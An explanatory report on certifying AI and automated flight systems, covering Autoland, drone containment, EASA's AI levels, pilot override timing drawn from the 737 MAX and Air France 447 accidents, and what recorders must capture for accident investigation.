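Garmin's Autoland, available on several types of small aircraft, is the best-known last-resort system for landing when the crew can't fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can start itself if the pilot appears unresponsive. It then chooses an airport and runway based on distance, fuel, terrain, weather, wind and runway length. It radios air traffic control, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot who has recovered can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

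The FAA first approved Autoland in May 2020, for emergency use only, on the single-engine Piper M600 under the rules for small aeroplanes. Garmin has not presented it as a trained network, and it almost certainly doesn't contain one, since no accepted way to approve one existed at the time. Conventional software can choose an airport by scoring each candidate on known quantities.

Restricting Autoland to emergencies makes its reliability target much easier to meet. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours. Without Autoland, every such event would probably end in a crash. If Autoland failed in one landing out of 100, it would still prevent 99% of those crashes. A runway finder that failed as often on routine approaches would be unacceptable. Autoland's designers have to worry more about the system activating when it isn't needed, because that would expose ordinary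 flights to its faults.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that the twin-engine aeroplane suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* says the pressurisation problem occurred at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated automatically. The aeroplane landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to King Air Magazine, it was built in 1984, and Blackhawk Aerospace installed Autoland in February 2025.

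*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (ABC News, 2025) reports that two pilots and no passengers were on board, and that the FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Flying reports that both pilots were conscious and, after some initial confusion, chose to monitor the system because conditions were complex. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aeroplane flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough for the crew to manage without cabin pressure.

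The landing shows that an older aeroplane with retrofitted equipment can complete the whole sequence in a real emergency. It is weak statistical evidence of reliability, because one success rules out only success rates below 5% with 95% confidence. It also did not test the situation Autoland is designed for, because two people were ready to disconnect the system.

### Drones that lose their link or leave their area

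The remote pilot of a small drone controls it by radio, and ordinary software can detect a lost link by counting the seconds since the last message. The drone then follows a stored procedure, such as hovering while it tries to reconnect, flying home along a planned route, or landing at a site chosen before take-off.

A drone needs navigation to return home, but radio jamming can disable navigation along with the link. Operators therefore add containment, which keeps a faulty drone away from people whatever caused the fault. The autopilot turns the drone back if it crosses an inner boundary, and separate equipment cuts the motors or opens a parachute if it crosses an outer one.

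The outer boundary needs empty ground beyond it. Without air resistance or wind, a drone flying at 20 m/s at a height of 120 m takes about five seconds to fall after its motors stop and travels about 100 m horizontally. A one-second delay before the motors stop adds 20 m, so the buffer must be at least 120 m wide. A parachute reduces the force of the impact, but a strong wind may then carry the drone much further.

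Engineers can build the lost-link procedure and the containment equipment with conventional software, even if a neural network does the normal flying. This is probably the easiest safety case for AI in flight, because the authority needs strong evidence only about the boundary. The approach doesn't work for an airliner, because terminating its flight would be unsafe over any ground.

### What China required of the EH216-S

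The EHang EH216-S carries up to two passengers and no pilot. It takes off vertically and flies up to 30 km at up to 130 km/h on 16 propellers (CGTN, 2023). China's aviation authority, the CAAC, issued special conditions for it in February 2022 and certified it in October 2023. China presented the conditions to the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, in *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022).

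The conditions require each catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable and never to result from a single failure. That is the familiar rule for airliners, though the Chinese text attaches no number to "extremely improbable". Several requirements concern how the aircraft must behave when something fails:

- Flight control must not depend on the data link. If the link is lost, the aircraft must keep flying independently and respond according to its own condition.
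- The links must be redundant, and if they use commercial mobile networks, they must use more than one provider.
- A propulsion failure must not require the remote crew to act immediately to keep the remaining propulsion running.
- No possible failure, whether in the aircraft's own system or in an external system that supports the flight, may take the aircraft outside its intended area of operation.
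- The system must keep the aircraft within its flight limits, even when the remote crew steer it manually.
- The cabin must protect passengers in an emergency landing well enough for them to get out.

The remote crew can talk to the passengers, receive warnings and take manual control, but the aircraft has to remain safe without them. Its short range helps, since a full-length flight at top speed lasts about 14 minutes. It can also land vertically, which gives it more places to land than an aeroplane has.

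The conditions state what the aircraft must achieve and leave EHang to agree the means of compliance with the CAAC. They don't mention machine learning or require conventional software. The certificate shows that an authority will approve a passenger aircraft without a pilot, but it isn't a precedent for approving a learned flight-control function.

### Evidence that the aircraft will fail safely

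An applicant seeking to certify the extended runway finder would begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists each way the function can fail and grades how severe the effect would be. Loss of guidance needs at least two entries, because its effect may be minor or major at 1,000 feet and hazardous at 50 feet.

EASA also wants the applicant to plan for inputs outside the declared limits. If conditions are outside the network's ODD but within the system's limits, as on a snowy runway, the system should keep delivering its function some other way. If they are outside the system's limits too, nothing can deliver the function, so the applicant needs monitoring, alerts and a crew procedure.

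Engineers then draw a fault tree, which starts with an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a conventional tree, they give failure rates only to hardware. EASA proposes that, where the safety assessment needs numbers for a learned component, the applicant should use the network's test results to conservatively estimate the probability of each way it can fail.

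The event "no usable guidance in the last 50 feet" happens if the finder and its fallback both fail, or if something they share fails. Suppose the finder lost its guidance in the last 50 feet on five of 100,000 test approaches, or one in 20,000. That rate could easily be too low by chance, so engineers should use the upper 95% confidence limit in the fault tree, which is about 10.5 in 100,000, or one in 9,500. To meet the target of one in 10 million, the fallback may then fail no more than about once in every 1,050 times it is needed. If engineers used the raw test result, they would allow it to fail once in 500.

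Even the higher figure covers only approaches like those in the test. EASA asks for a further margin based on the generalisation gap and warns that such error rates are averages. Applicants should also look for regions of the ODD where errors cluster, and either change the design or restrict its use there. EASA admits that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is still difficult. The number in the model-error box is therefore the least reliable in the tree, and an authority should ask how the result changes if that number is ten times higher.

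The fault tree predicts how the system will respond to failures, and fault injection tests the prediction. Engineers deliberately cause failures in a simulator, or with the real equipment on a test rig, and record whether the aeroplane reaches a safe state. For the runway finder, they could:

- cut off the camera feed
- repeat one frame for two seconds, during which the aeroplane travels 140 m
- move the reported runway sideways, either suddenly or by half a metre per second
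- disable the fallback just before the finder fails
- delay the warning to the crew

The frozen frame is an especially good test because the image looks ordinary and the network keeps producing a steady, confident output. The gradual shift matters because a monitor that checks for sudden jumps will miss it.

Engineers can use fault injection to test rare mistakes without waiting for the network to make them. They overwrite the network's output and repeat the same error at different heights from 1,000 feet to touchdown. Testing 20 faults at 25 heights in ten wind conditions takes 5,000 simulated approaches, which is manageable. But the tests show only how the aeroplane responds to the chosen errors, not how often those errors occur. An artificial error may also be easier to detect than a real one.

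Test flights with degraded sensors help check the simulator. The crew can fly with a dirty camera window, a disabled receiver or a misaligned camera, in clear weather so that a safety pilot can take over. These flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but they can reveal dependencies that the designers missed.

Those dependencies need their own analysis, because a fallback is useless if it depends on whatever has just failed. The table gives some examples for the runway finder.

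| What has failed | Fallback that fails too | Fallback that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Camera window | Conventional image processing | Radio beam |
| Satellite signal | An Autoland-style approach | Radio beam, or inertial sensors for a few seconds |
| Shared power supply | Any backup on that supply | A backup with its own battery |
| View of the runway, in fog | Landing by eye | Radio beam, or diversion |

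The applicant should trace the power, cooling, data, software and sensors that each fallback depends on, then remove each shared item in a test. The analysis also has to extend beyond the aeroplane, because a radio beam is a good fallback only at airports that have one, and the finder's main attraction was that it did not need one.

### What could rescue a pilotless aircraft

At EASA's Level 3, the AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time, so the crew can no longer serve as the fallback. The fallback could instead be AI that keeps working after a failure, simpler conventional equipment, or a pilot on the ground.

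The argument for fail-operational AI is that some tasks can't wait and have no conventional equivalent. If a lost link or low battery forces the aircraft to land immediately, and only a camera can find the landing site, the aircraft has to keep interpreting images. The designer would need at least two systems that fail on different images, perhaps using different sensors as well as different training data. Nobody has shown such independence at the failure rates a passenger aircraft requires. EASA is also reluctant to accept learned components at levels A and B.

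A conventional fallback is much easier to certify. It can also be much worse at the job than the AI, so the AI is still useful, despite the earlier objection that a simple system able to land the aircraft would leave it with nothing to do. The fallback may divert to a long runway 100 km away and inconvenience everyone on board, which is acceptable once in thousands of flights but not on every flight. Because a diversion takes time, it can help during the cruise but not at 50 feet.

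A remote pilot can deal with situations that no designer foresaw, provided the link works and the pilot can respond quickly enough. Suppose a remote pilot has to intervene once in 1,000 flight hours and the link is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If the two are independent, they will coincide about once in a million hours. If that would be catastrophic, it is 1,000 times too often. The Chinese conditions avoid the problem by requiring the EH216-S to cope without its link, so the remote crew is an extra protection.

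*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, describes two sublevels. At Level 3A, a person steps in remotely when the system raises an alert. At Level 3B, no person is involved, and an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the AI. If that oversight system were itself a trained network, it would need the same evidence as the AI it oversees. A conventional one would effectively be a run-time monitor and would have the same difficulty detecting a misread image.

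According to the same post, EASA also proposes to give credit for a "net safety benefit". An AI that is shown to make operations safer overall could be developed one assurance level lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. That might bring a level B function down to C, within reach of the draft industry standard. This would differ considerably from the second issue, which rules out reductions for learned items. The idea makes sense for a system like Autoland, where the alternative is usually a crash. But if a system replaces a working crew, the applicant would have to count the accidents the crew would have prevented, and nobody knows how to do that.

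None of this is binding yet. EASA's current rulemaking proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning. For advanced automation, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for each decision or action.

The FAA has begun with aircraft that carry no passengers. Its proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) fly beyond their operators' sight at up to 400 feet. A person would supervise largely automated flights without flying the drone by hand, and manufacturers would declare that their aircraft met accepted standards instead of obtaining type certificates. The EH216-S has a similar weight limit, 650 kg, but it carries people. The FAA's 2024 operating rules for air taxis were written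 for aircraft with a pilot on board.

Of the three, only conventional equipment seems able to support a passenger aircraft's safety case for now. The AI could do most of the flying, provided the aircraft always had enough height, energy and time for the conventional equipment to land it. That condition fails close to the ground, so the last part of the landing needs conventional guidance that keeps working after a fault.

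## Whether a person can override the system in time

A manufacturer can easily show that an override button works, but showing that a pilot will press it soon enough is much harder. The pilot has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it while the aeroplane still has room to change its path. The pilot can fail at any of these steps, so an authority needs evidence for each one.

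### About ten seconds at 200 feet

Suppose the extended runway finder is steering the autopilot through fog when its guidance goes wrong at 200 feet (61 m). At 70 m/s on a three-degree path, the aeroplane descends 3.7 m each second and would reach the ground in about 17 seconds.

The crew can't use all of that time. Assume the aeroplane has to stay at least 15 m above the ground until it is over the runway. After the pilot starts a go-around, the aeroplane keeps descending for about a second while the controls respond, then slows its descent at 2 m/s². In total it loses

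3.7 × 1 + 3.7² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 7 m,

so the pilot has to start the go-around by 22 m. That leaves (61 − 22) ÷ 3.7, or about 10.5 seconds. The reaction times in the table are assumptions.

| Step | Evidence needed | Prepared crew | Surprised crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment detects the error and warns | Measured miss rate and delay | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Pilot notices the warning | Trials with other alerts sounding too | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
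| Pilot understands it | Trials in which several faults look alike | 1.5 s | 5.0 s |
| Pilot decides to go around | Trials with a reason to continue, such as low fuel | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Pilot acts | Tests of the control's position, force and feel | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Total | | 4.5 s | 11.5 s |

The prepared crew has six seconds to spare, but the surprised crew is one second late. If the wrong guidance also steepens the descent to 6 m/s, the aeroplane needs more height to recover and the time available falls to about five seconds, which leaves even the prepared crew only about half a second to spare.

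If the equipment gives no warning, the crew has to notice the error by looking out. If they first see the runway at 100 feet, they have about 2.3 seconds before the last safe moment to go around. The prepared crew in the table needs 3.5 seconds after a warning, so a pilot in that position has no realistic chance to use the override.

### More than 20 overrides on one flight

Two accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX show the risk of assuming in a safety case that pilots will get through these steps quickly. Boeing added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to improve the aircraft's handling when the nose is high relative to the airflow. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was software that used no machine learning.

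The original MCAS acted on readings from one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aeroplane had two. Pilots could stop or reverse each stabiliser movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it permanently, the pilots had to recognise a runaway stabiliser and use two cutout switches.

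*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes three flights on which a sensor read far too high. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every movement, though the last few only partly, and the aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aeroplane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They stopped MCAS with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, turned it off again and landed safely.

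The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, discussed the cutout switches early and apparently used them. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the electric trim, which could have reversed the trim MCAS had already applied. The pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, the data recorder showed two short bursts of electric trim, which suggests that someone had reconnected it. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

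Boeing had assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure. It therefore classified the failure in normal flight as major, which meant the failure could be 10,000 times as frequent as one classified as catastrophic.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but only simulated the stabiliser moving. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore left out warnings that would make it hard for pilots to recognise that the stabiliser was moving.

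According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB's chairman said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. The NTSB said its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, leaving that to the investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to reassess the MAX and other airliners, taking into account all the alerts a fault would trigger, and it wanted foreign authorities to know about the problem. It asked the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to write them into its rules. It also called for standards for equipment that shows pilots which action matters most, and then for a requirement to install it. A joint FAA and industry study had already concluded in 2002 that the methods for assessing human error were poor.

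### Taking the stopwatch away

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software before the MAX could fly again. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for pilots to control the nose with the control column alone. The two flight control computers also monitor each other and stop faulty trim commands.

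The FAA (2022) describes a further problem that it and Boeing found during the review. After an extremely remote computer failure, the pilots would have had to act in time to keep control. The FAA decided that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure, so Boeing added the monitoring between computers.

Having the software limit how far the stabiliser moves is a better solution than relying on pilots to react faster. It works because the aeroplane can be high above the ground when the stabiliser moves. With the runway finder, limits on steering can give the pilot a few more seconds, but the time available still depends on how close the aeroplane is to the ground.

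### Four minutes and no diagnosis

Time alone isn't enough for a person to take over safely, as the loss of Air France flight 447 showed on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the speed probes of the Airbus A330 for about a minute at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected within seconds, leaving two pilots to fly by hand at night while the captain was resting. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane climbed and stalled. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

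This crew had roughly 25 times as long as the crew at 200 feet, but never worked out what was wrong. As the NTSB recounts, French investigators found that the series of failure messages didn't help the pilots diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect the messages with the right procedure. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, then came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

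The automation on the MAX kept taking control back, while the A330's gave up control all at once. A fail-passive runway finder would behave more like the A330's because it disconnects when it detects a fault. An applicant should therefore test what crews do in the seconds after it disconnects. A good handover leaves the aeroplane steady and shows one clear instruction, such as "go around", before any messages about the camera or the network.

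Nobody has settled how to design such alerts. In October 2024, an advisory subcommittee told the FAA (2024) that experiments were urgently needed on how alerts can best direct a crew's attention and guide its response to failures. That was five years after the NTSB's recommendations, and the subcommittee was repeating an earlier request.

### What surprise and trust do to pilots

Experiments have identified surprise and too much trust as separate causes of late or missing overrides. In an experiment published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the events were presented as they are in training, but their responses were worse and varied far more between pilots when the same events came unexpectedly. A test in which the crew knows what is coming therefore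 overstates average performance and understates how much pilots vary.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. In a 1998 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed more than half of the automation failures that came without an alert. Pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never displayed. A pilot watching steady, plausible cues from the runway finder has even less evidence that they are wrong.

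Two experiments on icing come closest to testing what an AI should show pilots. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave 27 pilots a decision aid for handling ice on the wings or tail. The correct response to one is wrong for the other. Accurate advice helped, but pilots did worse with inaccurate advice than with no aid. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) showed some of their 30 pilots a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence. Those pilots stalled less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

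This is good evidence for showing pilots the system's confidence, within limits. Icing leaves a pilot time to try one response and then another, but at 200 feet, reading a confidence figure uses part of the 10.5 seconds. The display is useful earlier in the approach, when a falling figure could prompt the crew to prepare for a go-around, which would move them towards the "prepared" column of the table. The figure also has to be low when the guidance is wrong. In Dario and colleagues' experiment, three monitors together missed about half of the network's errors. A high confidence figure beside a wrong cue would probably make pilots slower to doubt the cue.

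### Overriding from the ground

A remote pilot goes through the same steps, but the picture must first arrive by radio link and the command must return the same way. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite travels about 72,000 km in each direction, which takes 0.24 seconds. The link therefore adds about half a second, excluding processing time.

An aircraft on approach descends only 1.8 m during a half-second delay, so a single "go around" command can still work. The same delay is a much bigger problem for a remote pilot steering by hand, because each correction responds to where the aircraft was and arrives after it has moved on. Partly for this reason, the US Air Force for years had crews near the runway land its Predator and Reaper drones over a direct radio link. A remote override should therefore be one simple command that onboard equipment can carry out, and the aircraft needs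 its own response if the command never arrives.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
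- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Aviation rule-makers have to take account of these requirements because the Act amends the Basic Regulation. The last one has to be adapted for aircraft, because stopping the AI doesn't stop the aeroplane. If a runway finder goes blank at 50 feet in fog, it has stopped, but the aeroplane is not in a safe state. Article 14 also sets no time limit. Both MAX crews could reverse MCAS's output and interrupt it, so a design much like the original MCAS might satisfy a literal reading of the requirements for reversal and interruption.

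Under the second issue of EASA's Concept Paper, the AI should ask the user for a cross-check where procedures call for one, early enough for the user to intervene. It should accept the user's rejection of a proposal. When it fails, it should diagnose the failure, present the relevant information, propose a solution and help carry it out. Applicants should also train users to respond when monitoring shows that conditions have left the operational design domain (ODD) or that confidence is too low.

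EASA expects AI to change the mistakes people make. Users may follow wrong output without questioning it, and EASA thinks this will become more likely as the AI takes on more of the decision. They may also skip a task because they believe the AI is doing it. EASA wants applicants to reduce such errors through design and tests with as broad a range of users as possible.

EASA would have the AI inform the crew before it takes an action that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, partly to avoid startling them. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation. The pilot then has to rely on their training on the system, so an applicant can't use an explanation screen as evidence that a crew will understand a fault in the last 200 feet.

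These objectives require "timely" intervention and "sufficient" time but don't specify a number of seconds or a success rate. That is reasonable in guidance that covers everything from radios to air traffic control, but it leaves the hardest part, setting those figures, to each project. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Applicants could answer with a measured time budget.

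### From checking every decision to none

A person has less power to override the system at higher EASA AI levels. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the person can do | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 2A | Check every decision and intervene in every action | A pilot goes around although the AI has decided to land |
| 2B | Intervene in every action, while the AI takes some decisions fairly independently | A virtual co-pilot shares tasks with a single pilot |
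| 3A | Override selected decisions after an alert, when safety or security requires it | An operator supervising a fleet of drones ends one drone's flight |
| 3B | Nothing, because nobody is involved | None |

Automatic taxiing is an easy case for human override at Level 2. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* reports that, in the system EASA studied with Boeing, the crew monitor the taxiing and can override or disconnect the system at any time. They can look out of the window and stop the aircraft with the brakes in a few seconds.

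The change from Level 2B to Level 3A matters most for evidence. At Level 2, a watchful pilot may catch an error that the equipment missed. At Level 3A, the person waits for an alert, so they won't override an error that doesn't trigger one. The applicant can't count the monitor and the person as two separate protections, because the person depends on the monitor.

The operator's attention is also limited. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, each of which raises an alert once every ten hours, and each alert takes three minutes to resolve. The operator receives two alerts an hour and is busy 10% of the time, so about one alert in ten arrives while the operator is still resolving another. If a storm affects all the drones at once, the alerts will arrive together and a much larger share will have to wait.

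### When the machine should win

Sometimes the pilot is wrong or unable to act. EASA wants a Level 2B system to detect poor decisions by the user in time-critical situations and to respond only by alerting and assisting, though some conventional systems already do more than this.

On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g or raising the nose far enough to stall. A pilot who suddenly has to avoid a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest safe climb without judging the limit. On Boeing's 777, by contrast, pilots can exceed such limits by using more force.

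Envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within safe flight limits, depends on its sensors. On Air France 447, the computers withdrew the stall protection once the speed readings became unreliable, so the crew didn't have it when they needed it. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar readings as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the correct reading from the third, and the protection pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aeroplane lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent by holding the stick back. Only later did the crew disable the protection, by switching off an air-data unit.

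Automation has more limited authority in the US Air Force's F-16. Since 2014, the aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system has compared its predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. About a second and a half before a hard pull-up would be too late to clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick.

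The system's developers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. They put the system's purpose last because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system mostly avoids interrupting them by acting so late that a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up.

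In 2016, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep dive after its student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. His instructor radioed him to recover, but he couldn't respond. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten aircraft. That claim is better supported than most claims about prevented accidents, because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was heading and the pilot can say whether he was conscious.

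MCAS and the F-16's system can both move the controls without the pilot asking. The F-16's system acts once and briefly, when doing nothing would almost certainly be fatal, and the pilot can cancel it with one movement. The original MCAS could act repeatedly on one bad sensor reading when the aircraft would have been safe without it.

The runway finder could follow the F-16's example. If a conventional monitor detects a large error and the crew hasn't responded by the last safe height, the autopilot could start the go-around and let the pilot cancel it. That would help the surprised crew, who would otherwise respond a second late. The network would have no authority to force any action. Pilots' associations may still object because they want the pilot to start any action. A false alarm would also cause a needless go-around, but above about 22 m that is usually much safer than a late one.

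### Trials that could fail

An authority could require the applicant to measure how crews respond instead of assuming it. Testers would insert wrong guidance into the simulator at different heights, along with every alert the fault would trigger in flight, and record how long each step of the crew's response takes. The crews shouldn't know that the test is about the runway finder, and most of their approaches should be uneventful. Some approaches should come at the end of a long night, because the reduced-crew study showed how tired pilots can become.

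The choice of pilots matters just as much. For the MAX, the FAA and Boeing used Boeing's own pilots and airline crews selected by employer, licence, experience and crew position. This was an improvement on relying on assumptions, but pilots invited to evaluate the redesigned MAX were unlikely to be surprised by a stabiliser fault.

A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, GAMA (2023), reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes. Three of its 12 topics were pilot response time, representative pilots and assumptions about crews. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) treats manufacturers' own pilots as a separate category.

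Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale for flight tests of AI. Testers on board or on the ground use it to judge whether the AI performed properly and could reliably replace a human pilot. Such a scale can show how often a skilled observer would want to step in, but not how quickly an airline pilot who isn't expecting a problem would do so.

The results should be a distribution of times, because an authority that looked only at the median would rate two groups of crews equally even if one exceeded the time limit more often. Suppose both groups take a median of 5 seconds from the moment the guidance goes wrong. In the first group, the middle two-thirds take between 3.4 and 7.5 seconds, and in the second, between 2.7 and 9.1. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 3% of the first group and 11% of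 the second will exceed the 10.5-second limit.

If the finder gives wrong guidance once in 1,000 approaches and the pilots are the only protection, even a 3% chance of overriding it too late means a late override on about one approach in 30,000. Counting an approach as a flight hour, that is about 300 times the rate allowed for a hazardous failure.

Trials also cannot support a much stronger claim, because testers can surprise each crew with the same fault only once. If 59 independent, representative crews take part, the authority can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all crews would be no slower than the slowest of them. To show with the same confidence that 99% would respond in time, the applicant would need about 300 crews, or 600 pilots, with no late responses. The authority can therefore credit an override with catching perhaps 19 errors in 20, and the monitor and the limits on steering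 must protect against the rest.

The authority should also require an override that doesn't depend on the AI. The disconnect switch should cut the finder's commands directly, so the switch still works if the finder's computer has frozen. It should leave the other landing aids and the autopilot's basic functions working, since the cutout switches on the MAX took away a tool the pilots needed. The finder should stay disconnected until a pilot deliberately turns it back on.

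Finally, the applicant has to show that nobody will operate the control by accident. At Nagoya in 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 unintentionally triggered the go-around mode while landing. The crew pushed the control column forward to continue the approach, but this didn't disconnect the autopilot, which kept trimming the nose up against their input. The aeroplane stalled and 264 people died.

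The FAA is revising its 15-year-old guidance on cockpit controls, which covers touchscreens and speech recognition as well as switches and knobs. Comments on the draft closed on 24 September, according to AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026). For the runway finder, a physical switch under the pilot's thumb seems safest. A pilot can find it without looking, while a touchscreen is hard to use in turbulence and a spoken command takes time to say and interpret. A protective cover would reduce accidental presses, but if it took a second to lift, the aeroplane would descend another 3.7 m. The applicant should therefore run the timed trials with the cover fitted and count accidental disconnections in the same simulator.

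## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision after an accident

If the monitor misses the runway finder's error and the crew override it too late, investigators have to work out what happened from whatever the aircraft recorded. Suppose the finder guides an airliner onto a taxiway in haze. Investigators would have three aims:

- Establish what the system did: the position it reported at each moment, its stated confidence and the monitor's verdict.
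- Reproduce it, by running the same network on the same images and getting the same outputs. Engineers call this replay.
- Explain it, by finding out what in the images led the network to report a taxiway as the runway.

A record can be good enough for one of these aims and useless for the others.

### What today's recorders hold

ICAO sets the international rules in annexes to its founding convention. Annex 6 specifies which aircraft must carry flight recorders and how much data the recorders must retain. Annex 13 sets out how countries investigate accidents, with the sole aim of preventing future accidents.

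*Flight Recorders*, a standard from Singapore's aviation authority (CAAS), lists four kinds of crash-protected recorder. The table also shows the minimum each must retain under Annex 6 on large airliners that carry it.

| Recorder | What it holds | Minimum retained |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Speed, height, control positions, autopilot modes and other measurements | 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, radio calls and cockpit sounds | 2 hours, or 25 on airliners over 27 tonnes that are new since 2022 |
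| Airborne image recorder | Cockpit displays and controls | 2 hours |
| Data link recorder | Text messages exchanged with air traffic control | As long as the voice recorder |

Manufacturers build the recorders to a EUROCAE standard, ED-112. The memory has to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. *ED-112B* (2023) added recording of what electronic displays show the crew and which switches the crew use, to match a new requirement in Annex 6. The latest revision, *ED-112B Change1* (2025), changes the tests for deep-sea pressure and immersion in seawater.

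For the landing on the taxiway, the flight data recorder would show the autopilot following its guided path with almost no deviation. The satellite position would show that the path led to the wrong place. The new display recordings would show which cues the pilots had, which would help explain why nobody intervened.

None of these recorders would hold the finder's camera images, the model version, the model's confidence or the monitor's output. Without the images, investigators can't tell whether haze hid the runway or the network made an error on a clear image. If the crew received no warning, investigators need the monitor's output to tell whether the monitor missed the error or detected it but the alert failed to reach the cockpit. Those faults need different repairs. The model version matters because an airline may have installed an update on only half its fleet.

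### A test car's last 5.6 seconds

One of the fullest public reconstructions of a fatal accident involving machine learning is of a car crash. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its computers logged the system's classification and predicted path for each object. The NTSB used this log to build a timeline, shown here slightly shortened.

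| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
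| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no faults. The problem was in the software, which discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and never classified her as a pedestrian.

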